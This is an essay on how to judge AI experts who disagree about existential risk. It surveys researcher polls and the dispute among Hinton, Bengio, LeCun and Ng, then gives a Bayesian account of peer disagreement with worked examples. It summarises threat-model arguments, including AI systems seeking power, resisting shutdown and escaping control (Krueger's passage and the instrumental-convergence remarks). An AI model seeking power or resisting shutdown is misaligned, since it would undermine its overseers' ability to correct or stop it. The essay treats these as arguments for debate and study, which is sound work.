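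In a larger survey that Walsh then ran, 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences gave a median date of 2061 for an even chance that computers could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median was 2039 among readers of a news website, and it had been 2040 among Müller and Bostrom's respondents. So Etzioni was right to suspect that the wider field expected a longer wait. Walsh still thought Etzioni's question was too ambiguous to support many conclusions, and his own survey covered jobs and dates, so it could not show how many of these researchers were afraid.

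People who build AI may not be the best judges even of when advanced AI will arrive. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, called the prospect of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One anecdote proves little about experts in general, but Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic who led AI research at Meta, Facebook's parent company, complains of the opposite error in his own field. He says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, from May 2026, that AI researchers have a long history of overestimating how soon machines will overtake people. If he is right, skill at building AI is a poor guide to when such machines will arrive, and there is even less reason to think it a good guide to what they would do.

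Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had supplied. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure concern. Another Fellow, whose comment appears in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, had at least given a reason for doubt that readers can assess without knowing who offered it. People can write programs that excel at a single task, this Fellow said, but the world does not divide neatly into single tasks.

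Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered a list of unworried experts with a list of worried ones, limited to prestigious researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superintelligence. Since the compiler chose people partly for their opinion, the list can't show how common that opinion is. It can refute the claim that no expert holds it, unless someone redefines "expert" to exclude the people listed.

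A hint of that change appears in experts' answers to the website Metafact, which MacDonald collects in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* Of ten people with expertise in AI, eight thought an existential threat unlikely or extremely unlikely, one thought it likely and one thought it near certain. One contributor attributed the calls for regulation to people with "no real knowledge of AI" and said that "real AI experts" shared the contributor's view, with two or three exceptions. Allowing exceptions means the argument is not completely circular, but two of the ten respondents already disagreed, so two or three seems a low estimate for the whole field.

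### What builders knew of the arguments

People who build AI might still be the best judges of its danger if they had also studied the case for worrying about it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, doubted that they had, and described how he reached that opinion in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (*New Scientist*, 19 April 2023). Before 2012, he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. After ten years in the field, he had concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had led to disappointment, so researchers limited their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When others raised the question again, Krueger says, researchers were "too quick to dismiss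 outsiders as ignorant", although in his experience the researchers themselves were often ignorant of the arguments.

Anyone could test this accusation by asking a researcher to state the arguments. Krueger's first argument is that human intelligence let people outcompete other species for resources, and many of those species died out, so more capable machines might do the same to us. For his second, he imagines a system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. He thinks many people might choose to deploy it.

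The second argument becomes more worrying if many people take the gamble. If 100 people each took it independently, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A researcher could make an informed objection, such as that 1% is far too high for any system people would really build, or that governments would step in after the first few close calls. But a researcher who has never encountered the argument can offer only a general impression that things will be fine. Krueger's evidence is his own experience, and he doesn't say how many of his colleagues had never encountered the argument. His account is a reason to ask a particular sceptic what they have read, but not to assume that they have read nothing.

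### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Within weeks, anyone who considered builders the experts faced a hard case. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. According to Walsh, Hinton had also taken part in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni had counted him among the people who should really know. Hinton knew at least as much about neural networks in 2023 as he had in 2016. If someone had trusted his judgement before he became alarmed and called him incompetent afterwards, the obvious explanation would be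 that they disliked his conclusion.

Bengio's history raises a similar problem for both sides. On his website, he recalls reading Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication. He says he understood its argument about machines whose behaviour departs from human intentions, but that the book did not change his fundamental beliefs. He became publicly alarmed only in 2023. Equating understanding with alarm implies that he did not understand the argument in 2022, while equating it with calm implies that he stopped understanding it a year later. A much simpler explanation is that he understood it throughout and changed his mind about how much it mattered.

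LeCun came closest to saying that fears about AI count only when they come from people who build it. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous to humanity* (2023) quotes him as saying that people terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". That claim allows for exceptions and may have been numerically true. He also said that doing a doctorate and getting work through peer review teaches scientists not to delude themselves, a remark discussed in Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). But Hinton and Bengio, who were alarmed, had as much of that training as anyone.

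At first LeCun doubted that Hinton and Bengio were exceptions. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quotes a Facebook discussion in which LeCun said he thought neither man saw a significant chance of AI killing everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected him, pointing out that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and had written about possible catastrophe, and that Hinton had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun answered, apparently about Bengio, that the worry was about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems rather than a sudden takeover by a machine. That is a real distinction, and Bengio may have held that view at the time. Still, much as Etzioni had done with Russell, LeCun continued to treat someone as an expert while interpreting his opinion in a way that removed the alarm.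 By early June both Hinton and Bengio had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which ruled out this interpretation.

LeCun also gave arguments. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" and described the fear of a takeover as "a projection of human nature on machines". He said that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system if they realised it was unsafe. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered because turbojets did not exist yet, but engineers later made them extremely reliable.

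Someone who knows nothing about LeCun's career can evaluate these arguments. Engineers made jets reliable partly by studying the ones that crashed, but people alarmed about AI fear an accident that leaves nobody to study it. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post observes that "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". The first claim depends on how much warning people would get and on whether a company such as Meta would really stop. LeCun could reply that dangerous abilities will appear gradually, giving engineers many small failures to learn from, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

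In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun extends the same comparison to competence, saying that imagining how a turbojet might fail takes little skill but designing a reliable one takes "real expertise". This is true of turbojets, but the people who decide whether an engine is safe enough to fly don't need to be able to design one. Hinton and Bengio would pass a test of design skill anyway.

Other critics in 2023 mostly objected to something other than the two men's competence. In an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company and was now "skipping over" present harms such as discrimination and hate speech. In the same report, Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, called the fearmongering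 "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), which placed Hinton and Bengio in the safety camp, used a historian's phrase, "wishful worries", for their kind of fear. It also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course. Mitchell criticised Hinton's priorities, while Gomez and Brooks made claims about the technology that later events could contradict.

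That autumn LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to keep AI research under lock and key, according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). LeCun was objecting to the effects of their warnings, and his objection could be correct whether or not AI is dangerous. Bengio replied that LeCun was claiming there was no problem when "nobody knows". VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes LeCun accusing some technology leaders of exaggerating the risk and having an "unwarranted superiority complex". He did not say this of Hinton and Bengio, and he posted a photograph of the three of them with a caption about good friends who disagree.

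No critic said in these statements that Hinton or Bengio did not understand AI. The closest is Disconnect's *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI*, which tells readers not to listen to the "godfather of AI". The article grants that Hinton made important contributions, but reports that many researchers think he has fallen for the ELIZA effect, the tendency, named after a 1960s chatbot, to credit a program with a mind because it produces humanlike conversation. This diagnosis is circular if the only evidence for it is that Hinton thinks machines are nearing human intelligence. But the article also discusses one of his reasons, that artificial neural networks were modelled on biological brains. A critic can answer him without the diagnosis by showing that the resemblance is too loose to support his conclusion.

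### "Just another set of tools"

The appeal to the nature of the technology is harder to assess, because people mean different things when they call AI a tool. They may mean that today's systems have no desires, that no computer could ever pursue aims of its own, or that some person is always responsible for what a machine does. Someone alarmed about AI can accept that today's systems have no desires and that people are responsible for them. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that the risk need not come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". In their account, it comes from deploying an optimisation process (one that searches for the best way to achieve an objective) that is more intelligent than the people who set its objective, when the results may be irreversible. A system can pursue an objective without having desires, as a chess program does when it takes an undefended queen.

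A person's fear of AI does not show that they think it is alive. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, says in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that Hinton thinks neural networks understand the world, while he himself thinks they do not. He also suspects that Hinton expects AGI sooner than he does. Yet he describes both of them as "really, deeply worried about AI". Part of Marcus's worry is about misinformation, which a system could spread without understanding it.

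LeCun has stated the tool view in a form his opponents can dispute. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post quotes LeCun as saying that intelligent systems would want to take over only if people designed them to, which people obviously would not do. People alarmed about AI disagree because they believe instrumental convergence would make systems want power even if no one designed them to. If LeCun treated his claim as something everyone who understands AI already knows, he would be assuming the point in dispute.

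His remarks to Axios in May 2026 are more careful than that. He said AI is "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient" and that nothing qualitative separates it from earlier technological revolutions. He called the fear of extinction wrong, and "extremely destructive" because some teenagers had become depressed about it. But he did not say that frightened people misunderstand how AI works. He blamed company heads who have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and he told people to ask economists about jobs. He also gave a technical reason for doubt, which was that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning".

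In an earlier newspaper interview, which TechSpot summarises, LeCun had given a longer list of what language models lack, adding persistent memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world. This was evidence that others could check, because people can test systems for all of these. However, the list would no longer support the conclusion that AI is harmless if systems gained these abilities. LeCun told his Paris audience in 2023 that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. His disagreement with Hinton is therefore partly about when this will happen and whether engineers will know how to control those machines, and calling AI a "tool" doesn't settle either question.

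The linguist Emily Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match photographs and generate text. When scientists speak earnestly of thinking machines, she says, they take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Anyone can confirm that these programs work differently, and this is a good answer to people who think that progress in one is progress in all. But it does not address worries about one particular kind of system, whatever that system is called.

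Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026) describes a cruder version of this view on the political left, which it says has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. It quotes the magazine *n+1* calling the word "intelligence" a feat of marketing. Marketing may well explain why companies like the word, but you have to examine a product to find out what it can do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worked out a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject both utopian and dystopian views that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. They present their view as a rival to the superintelligence view and leave readers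 to compare the two.

### Sceptics who ask and test

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had dismissed the risk from AI for years. In 2015 he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5*. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* (2023), he called talk of doom another type of hype, though he admitted that he had been too optimistic about self-driving cars.

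Then Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, and Ng responded with a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), in which he said he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Zuckerberg had said "I don't understand it" in 2017 to rebuke the people he disagreed with, but Ng took his own puzzlement as a reason to find out more. He wrote that he felt a responsibility to "make sure I really understand the risk", especially because he thought highly of some of the people who believed in it. He said he would talk to several of them and report what he learned.

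Ng openly took a side. He listed the good that AI does in medicine, education and road safety. He cited a colleague's view that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the fear, and repeated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a moral panic. The last two points are weak, because nobody had counted the quiet majority that the letter mentioned, and the fact that people once feared novels and lifts doesn't show that every later fear is mistaken. But Ng avoided circular dismissal by treating disagreement from Hinton and Bengio, whom he respected, as evidence that he, rather than they, might have missed something.

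He did speak to Hinton. Analytics India Magazine reports that both men thought AI researchers needed to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had done. Hinton worried that other people could pick whichever opinion suited them as long as researchers disagreed.

By October, Ng's tone was harsher. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that large technology companies were "creating fear" of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He may have been right about some companies' motives, but the charge fits Hinton badly, since Hinton had left a large technology company to talk about the danger. Even so, Ng was not saying that people who feared extinction did not understand AI.

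Kapoor and Narayanan have designed tests that could count against their own view. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study how AI changes society and what slows those changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited by how slowly people and institutions change. They complain that people who expect superintelligence to transform everything often ignore such limits. They also give their opponents' reason, that an all-powerful superintelligence would remove them. One such limit is in medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the next step is to ask whether people can make testing faster, and they criticise those who treat the delay as the end of the discussion.

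Kapoor and colleagues take a similar approach to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates research on AI. Many forecasts of sudden, explosive progress depend on it. The researchers say they take it seriously because their own model of progress differs from the one behind most such forecasts. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. To measure that gap, they had AI agents carry out open-ended research and gave the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who rejected them. They plan to repeat the exercise regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, that will be evidence against the researchers' view, without anyone first having to decide who understands AI.

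## How much a dissent should change your mind

Anyone who wants to treat dissenters fairly has to decide how much weight a dissent deserves, a question that people who dismiss every dissenter never face. Probability theory supplies much of the answer. The easiest case to start with is a disagreement in which nobody has any credentials to attack.

### Two judges at a horse race

Elga imagines that you and a friend watch a race between two horses. Beforehand, you consider her a peer, meaning that you think she is as likely as you to be right if you disagree. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B won. Elga argues that you should still think she is as likely as you to be right.

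Suppose instead that you are entitled to be 70% sure you are right, simply because the judgement is yours. You and your friend judge many more races without learning the results, and each time you disagree, you are 70% sure you are right. By your figures, after 20 disagreements there is a 95% chance that you were right in more than half of them. After 100, the chance is over 99.99%. You would be practically certain that you were the better judge without having learned the result of a single race, which is known as bootstrapping. If your friend followed the same rule, she would become just as certain that she was the better judge.

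Elga says this is absurd even if you did judge the races more accurately. Your only evidence is a list of disagreements, and the list would look the same if she were the better judge. If one of you is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and your mistakes are unrelated, you will disagree on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the races, whichever of you is the more accurate judge. Elga compares bootstrapping to testing your colour vision by looking at a wall, seeing red, and counting that as a success.

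Some philosophers hold that whoever in fact read the evidence correctly may keep their opinion, and only the other person has to change theirs. They would allow bootstrapping only to the better judge, but Elga replies that it is no more legitimate for the better judge than for the worse one. These philosophers' view is more attractive when people can lay out their reasons, since someone who has followed a valid proof has better grounds for her opinion than someone who has misread it. But then she can show the proof to others, and doesn't need to rely on the bare fact that her opponent disagrees.

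Elga lets you discount your friend's view if you have a reason. If you would have said beforehand that she is the mistaken one in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% sure you are right when you disagree on a hot day. Her answer itself can also count against her. In an example Elga takes from Christensen, you and a friend calculate the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. You can trust your own figure because you would have expected an answer that strikes you as insane to be wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disagreements, you should think you are equally likely to be right. Many people on each side of the AI dispute find the other side's answer insane, and they have no settled disagreements about AI catastrophe to show how often each side is wrong.

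### One dissent in numbers

Most dissenters aren't exact equals, and you are usually unsure how good they are. Suppose that before hearing from a dissenter, D, you give the disputed conclusion, C, a probability of 0.90. This is your prior. You think there is a 0.70 probability that D is competent, meaning that D gets questions like this one right 80% of the time. Otherwise D guesses and is right half the time. You chose the figures about D's reliability without knowing what D thinks of C, and Christensen's Independence principle would also require you to choose them without relying on your argument for C.

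Now D rejects C. If C is true, a competent D had a 20% chance of rejecting it and a guesser had a 50% chance. If C is false, those chances were 80% and 50%. Writing the vertical bar for "given that":

P(dissent | C true) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29

P(dissent | C false) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

These are the likelihoods, and their ratio measures how strong the evidence is. D's dissent is about two and a half times as likely if C is false as if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, combines the likelihoods with your prior to give a new probability, the posterior:

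P(C | dissent) = (0.90 × 0.29) / (0.90 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.71) = 0.261 / 0.332 = 0.79

The same rule tells you what to think of D. Since you were 90% sure of C, you expected a competent D to reject it with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and a guesser to reject it with probability 0.50. So

P(D competent | dissent) = (0.7 × 0.26) / 0.332 = 0.55

The disagreement lowers both figures. You can reasonably think somewhat less of D for disagreeing with you, as long as you also become somewhat less sure of C. If three such people reached their dissenting opinions independently, your probability for C would fall to 0.79, then 0.60, then 0.38, and you should then think C more likely to be false than true.

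The example assumes that you are a better judge than D, because you are 90% sure of C while D's overall chance of being right is only 71%. If you had thought D would be right 90% of the time, the formula would have lowered your confidence in C to exactly 50%, which is Elga's answer for the horse race.

People do seem to revise their opinions of the claim and the dissenter at the same time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) cites experiments with simple written scenarios as evidence, including those in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018). But people may revise their opinion of the dissenter far too much. In a study of trust in experts on abortion, described by the UCI School of Social Ecology, agreement with the expert's politics affected trust more than twice as much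 as the expert's credentials did. Participants trusted a doctor whose opinion they disagreed with no more than a mechanical engineer with little relevant experience. In the worked example, a single dissent reduces the probability that D is competent by only about a fifth. Abortion is partly a moral question, though, so the participants may have been judging the experts' values as well as their knowledge.

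### Three mistakes

The likelihoods of 0.29 and 0.71 already allow for a 30% chance that D was guessing. D's dissent lowers D's probability of competence to 0.55, but if you then reweigh the dissent using that figure, you count it twice, and C falls to 0.82 instead of 0.79.

Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake "pre-screening". They argue that it explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts are credible. In their model it produces confirmation bias and makes people's final opinions depend on the order in which they met the experts. The worked example shows both effects on a small scale. Suppose you hear from two people with D's credentials, one who accepts C and one who rejects it. Their opinions should cancel out and leave your confidence in C at 0.90. If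 you count each opinion twice, your confidence rises to 0.92 when the dissenter speaks first and 0.93 when the supporter does, even though the two opinions are evenly divided.

A cruder mistake is to treat every dissenter as incompetent. By assumption, incompetent people are only guessing, so they are equally likely to reject C whether it is true or false. The probability of C therefore stays at 0.90 however many people dissent. People who make this mistake usually still count their supporters as competent. Suppose ten people with D's credentials reject C and three accept it, all independently. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of C to about 0.02, but counting only the three who accept it raises the probability to 0.99.

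The third mistake is to let "competent" mean "accepts C". Saying that 70% of the people who study the subject are competent then means only that 70% of them accept C, and the definition doesn't make that share any larger if C is true than if it is false. The probability of meeting a dissenter is therefore 0.30 either way, so a dissent leaves the probability of C at 0.90. The probability of meeting a supporter is 0.70 either way, so agreement leaves it at 0.90 too. Anyone who defines competence this way can no longer cite the experts on their own side as support. Someone alarmed about AI could not appeal to Hinton and Bengio, and someone dismissive could not appeal to the many engineers who are unworried.

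Competent people may accept C because it is true, as a believer in C might argue. But showing this would again require a test of competence that doesn't mention C.

The table gives the probability of C, starting from 0.90, after each way of treating people with D's credentials who formed their opinions independently.

| How you treat their opinions | One dissent | Three dissents | Three agreements |
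|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Count each opinion twice | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Call every dissenter incompetent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Let "competent" mean "accepts C" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

### When you are almost certain

Now suppose you start with C at 0.999 and leave everything else as it was. After D's dissent, Bayes' rule lowers C only to 0.998, while D's probability of competence falls from 0.70 to 0.48. This discount is correct arithmetic, although a circular reasoner would respond in much the same way. People also sensibly react this way to Elga's forecaster who expects eggplants to fall from the sky.

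The result depends on the 0.999, but the dispute is about whether anyone should be that sure of C. Someone who gives C a probability of 0.001 and meets a believer with D's credentials will do the same calculation, mark the believer down to 0.48 and keep their own opinion. Both people have calculated correctly, but at least one of them is far too sure, and they can't work out which from the calculation.

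Even here the discount has limits. If you were completely certain of C, D would still have a 0.14 / 0.29 = 48% chance of being competent after one dissent, so you could not conclude that D plainly doesn't understand the subject. Eight independent dissenters would lower your confidence in C from 0.999 to 0.44.

A long series of disagreements with the same person lowers your estimate of their competence more than a single disagreement does. Suppose you hold ten unrelated claims at 0.90 each and D rejects all ten. Each rejection is about half as likely from a competent D as from a guesser, so after ten of them D's probability of competence is about 0.003. This inference is fair if nine in ten of the claims you hold at 0.90 have turned out to be true. If 0.90 only expresses how sure you feel, you are bootstrapping, and Bayes' rule does not prevent this. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*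 (2012) considers treating your beliefs and another person's as readings from two thermometers. It then seems that you can't reasonably trust your own reading over theirs unless you already had a reason to.

### When dissenters share a source

The fall to 0.38 after three dissents is justified only if the dissenters reached their opinions independently. Elga accepts that if 99 people you regard as your equals at arithmetic independently get one answer and you get another, you should become extremely confident in theirs. If 98 of them copied from the ninety-ninth, you have only one independent answer against yours.

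The same is true of D and two friends. If the friends repeat what D told them, their dissents add nothing and C stays at 0.79. If you think it equally likely that they copied D and that all three worked independently, C falls to 0.73. That is much closer to 0.79 than to the 0.38 for three independent dissents, because three people are more likely to say the same thing if two of them are copying.

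People can also share a source less directly. Perhaps the three trained in the same department, so that either all of them are competent or none is, but each examined the question separately. C then falls to 0.49. Together, their dissents count for much more than one person's but less than those of three people with unrelated training.

The same applies to people who agree with you. If a hundred people became alarmed about AI after reading the same few writers, or a hundred engineers learned from the same few teachers that the worry is silly, neither group provides close to a hundred independent opinions. Your own 0.90 may have come from those writers or teachers too, in which case you have already counted their views.

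### Learning whom to trust from what they say

In the worked example, you already had an estimate of D's competence. Ideally, you could instead start with a rough guess and learn how reliable people are from what they tell you. Merdes and colleagues examined the two leading mathematical models of how to do this. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model a source as either always right or answering at random. Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability, from perfect accuracy to systematic lying. In both models, a report that surprises you changes your belief and lowers your trust in its source. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested people with independent sources and with sources that shared a background, and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model as a description of what people do.

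Merdes and colleagues tested how well revising trust in a source works by simulating agents that each heard ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. The agents began with even odds on the hypothesis and about two-thirds trust in the source. Another agent kept its trust at that level whatever it heard. The agents that revised their trust ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of the agent that didn't. None of them could handle a systematic liar. Because they began by trusting the source a little, they mistook consistent falsehoods for consistent truths.

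Then the researchers told the agents how often hypotheses of this kind were true. Agents using Olsson's model now estimated the source's reliability much better, at least when such hypotheses were nearly always true or nearly always false. But their beliefs about the hypothesis improved only in some conditions and became worse in others. When the hypothesis was very likely or very unlikely from the start, the agents virtually ignored the reports, as someone who assigns C a probability of 0.999 virtually ignores D.

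Neither model can accurately estimate a source's reliability without a record of past predictions to check. People who argue about AI catastrophe have no such record on the question that divides them. They may have records on other questions, including related ones, but then they have to decide how well success on those predicts success on this one.

Merdes and colleagues also found that after one report, your opinion of the source and your opinion of the hypothesis are no longer independent. In the worked example, D's dissent leaves D 48% likely to be competent if C is true and 79% likely if C is false, a difference hidden by the average of 55%. Suppose D then examines two further bodies of evidence and rejects C each time. If you keep track of the connection, the probability of C ends at 0.49. If you carry forward only the overall probabilities of C and of D's competence after each dissent,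 it ends at 0.52, and in other cases the order of the reports will affect the answer. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes a similar problem for a learner who observes an expert's results without knowing how the expert chooses. Updating beliefs about the world and the expert separately can lead to bias, but updating them together is in general intractable.

The models so far assume that people reason without bias. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) drop that assumption in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. Their agents judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. When that reasoning is a poor guide to the truth, a small bias can make them trust an unreliable source that shares their ideology over an accurate neutral one. Suppose your conclusions have a correlation of 0.1 with the facts,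 and you know it. Even a perfectly accurate source will then have a correlation of only 0.1 with your conclusions. If your conclusions also have a correlation of 0.1 with your party's line, a source that repeats the party line will match them equally well, and you will take it to be perfectly accurate.

In this model, the agents may also become overconfident in their own reasoning, and hearing from a wider range of sources may not help. That is discouraging for anyone who judges AI experts by whether they seem to make sense, since most people's own reasoning is probably a weak guide on such a hard question. Even without bias, two people's beliefs can polarise merely because they started with different degrees of trust in their sources, as Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*.

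A listener can judge credibility better if she has some knowledge of her own that she has good reason to trust. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, conclude from their model that a rational judgement of someone's credibility has to be based on something that speaker and listener both know. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, work out how much such knowledge helps a judge choose between an expert, who knows the answer, and a quack, who knows nothing. In their model, the answer is a point on a line and the judge has a rough estimate of where it lies, so she can rule out any claim that is too far from her estimate to be true. Their example is someone pretending to be a historian of Rome who says something that can't be right because Roman numerals had no zero.

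In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert tells the truth and always passes this check. The quack picks points uniformly at random and passes only by luck. If the line runs from −1 to 1, the quack passes about 10% of the time when the judge's reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, and almost half the time when it can be wrong by up to 0.5. When both speakers pass, the judge can't tell which is the expert. The check works because her reading is tied to the facts and she got it without help from either speaker. If she adopted one speaker's answer and marked the other down for contradicting it, she would learn nothing about which was the expert.

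## Judging a dissenter without using the disputed reasoning

The calculations in the last section started from an estimate of D's competence. A circular reasoner bases that estimate on D's answer, whereas Independence is a rule for making it without the disputed reasoning. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), wants to block this argument: someone disagrees with me about P; P is true; so she is wrong about P, and I can ignore her however reliable she usually is. If this were acceptable, a beginner could use it to dismiss every expert in a field.

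Independence is the principle that when you evaluate someone's opinion about P to decide whether to change your own, you must not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own belief about P. You can still consider the person's training, their record, how long they spent on the question, and whether they are tired, drunk, biased or joking. You can also use facts about your own reasoning, such as that you did it in a hurry, but you can't assume that it was correct. A good test is whether you could have made the evaluation before you saw the problem. You can say in advance that a sum you check four times on a calculator will probably come out right, but not that the answer will be 43.

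Someone alarmed about AI can fairly ask whether an optimist has read the arguments, how his past forecasts turned out, and whether he owns shares in an AI company. She should not treat his rejection of the disputed claim that advanced AI will seek power as proof of poor judgement. Someone dismissive of AI risk can ask the same questions about her, but should not treat her fear as proof that she is confused about computers.

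### Later refinements

In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) applies the principle to any warning that your thinking may have gone wrong. A hospital doctor who works out a dose after 27 hours awake can't reassure himself that tiredness did no harm by rereading the chart and noting that it supports that dose, even if it does. Disagreement is only one such warning. A researcher whose friends all expect catastrophe, or whose salary depends on there being none, has a warning even before anyone disagrees.

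In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen tries to say exactly what you should set aside. In his example, Alicia hears two facts about some people's birthdays, works out that a third must follow, and is 99% sure of it. Then she learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people get 30% of such problems wrong while feeling clear-headed. She should lower her confidence to about 70%. She gets that figure by treating herself as a measuring instrument and asking how often a confident answer from someone in her condition is right. The two facts still prove the third, but she can't use that proof to show that the drug didn't affect her.

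She can still use the evidence to judge the dissenter. Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill and disagree, and you know that your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them. If the bill has three 7s, you can trust her answer less. You have used the figures on the bill to judge your friend without redoing the sum. Similarly, if the case for C involves a lot of statistics and D is known to be poor at statistics, you can give D's opinion less weight without assuming that the statistics support C.

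Nobody could list all the evidence to set aside in the AI dispute, since it comes from computer science, economics, history and other fields. Christensen considers a similar dispute between Dora, who thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, and Esa, who thinks a meteor did. He suggests that Dora set aside what all her evidence shows about the extinction. She then asks how likely she is to be right, given that she reached her view from that evidence and that someone equally well qualified reached a different one.

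### The restaurant bill

Elga's case of the $28 and $280 shares looks like a counterexample to Independence. Elga answered it by asking what you would have expected beforehand of an answer that strikes you as insane. Christensen explained it slightly differently. In his version, which Bogardus (2009) quotes in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, you get $43 and your friend gets $450, which is more than the whole table owes. You know you checked your answer against common sense, and her answer suggests that she didn't. Such a check goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic.

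Christensen later took on a harder case, in which neither answer is absurd. You get $43 and your friend gets $45, but you have each done the sum several times on paper and with a calculator. Many people think you should still trust your own answer. Christensen agrees, because you know that you aren't joking, lying or on drugs, and you can't be as sure that your friend isn't.

This matters only after careful checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that people make a mistake in one of every 20 sums they do in their heads, and that there is one chance in 1,000 that your friend is joking or otherwise not herself. If you disagree after mental arithmetic, the chance that she is wrong is about 0.051 / 0.101, or 50.5%. If repeated checking cuts mistakes to one in a million, disagreements become very rare, and when one happens the chance that she is wrong is about 0.001001 / 0.001002, or 99.9%.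 The calculation doesn't depend on what your answer was, so it satisfies Independence.

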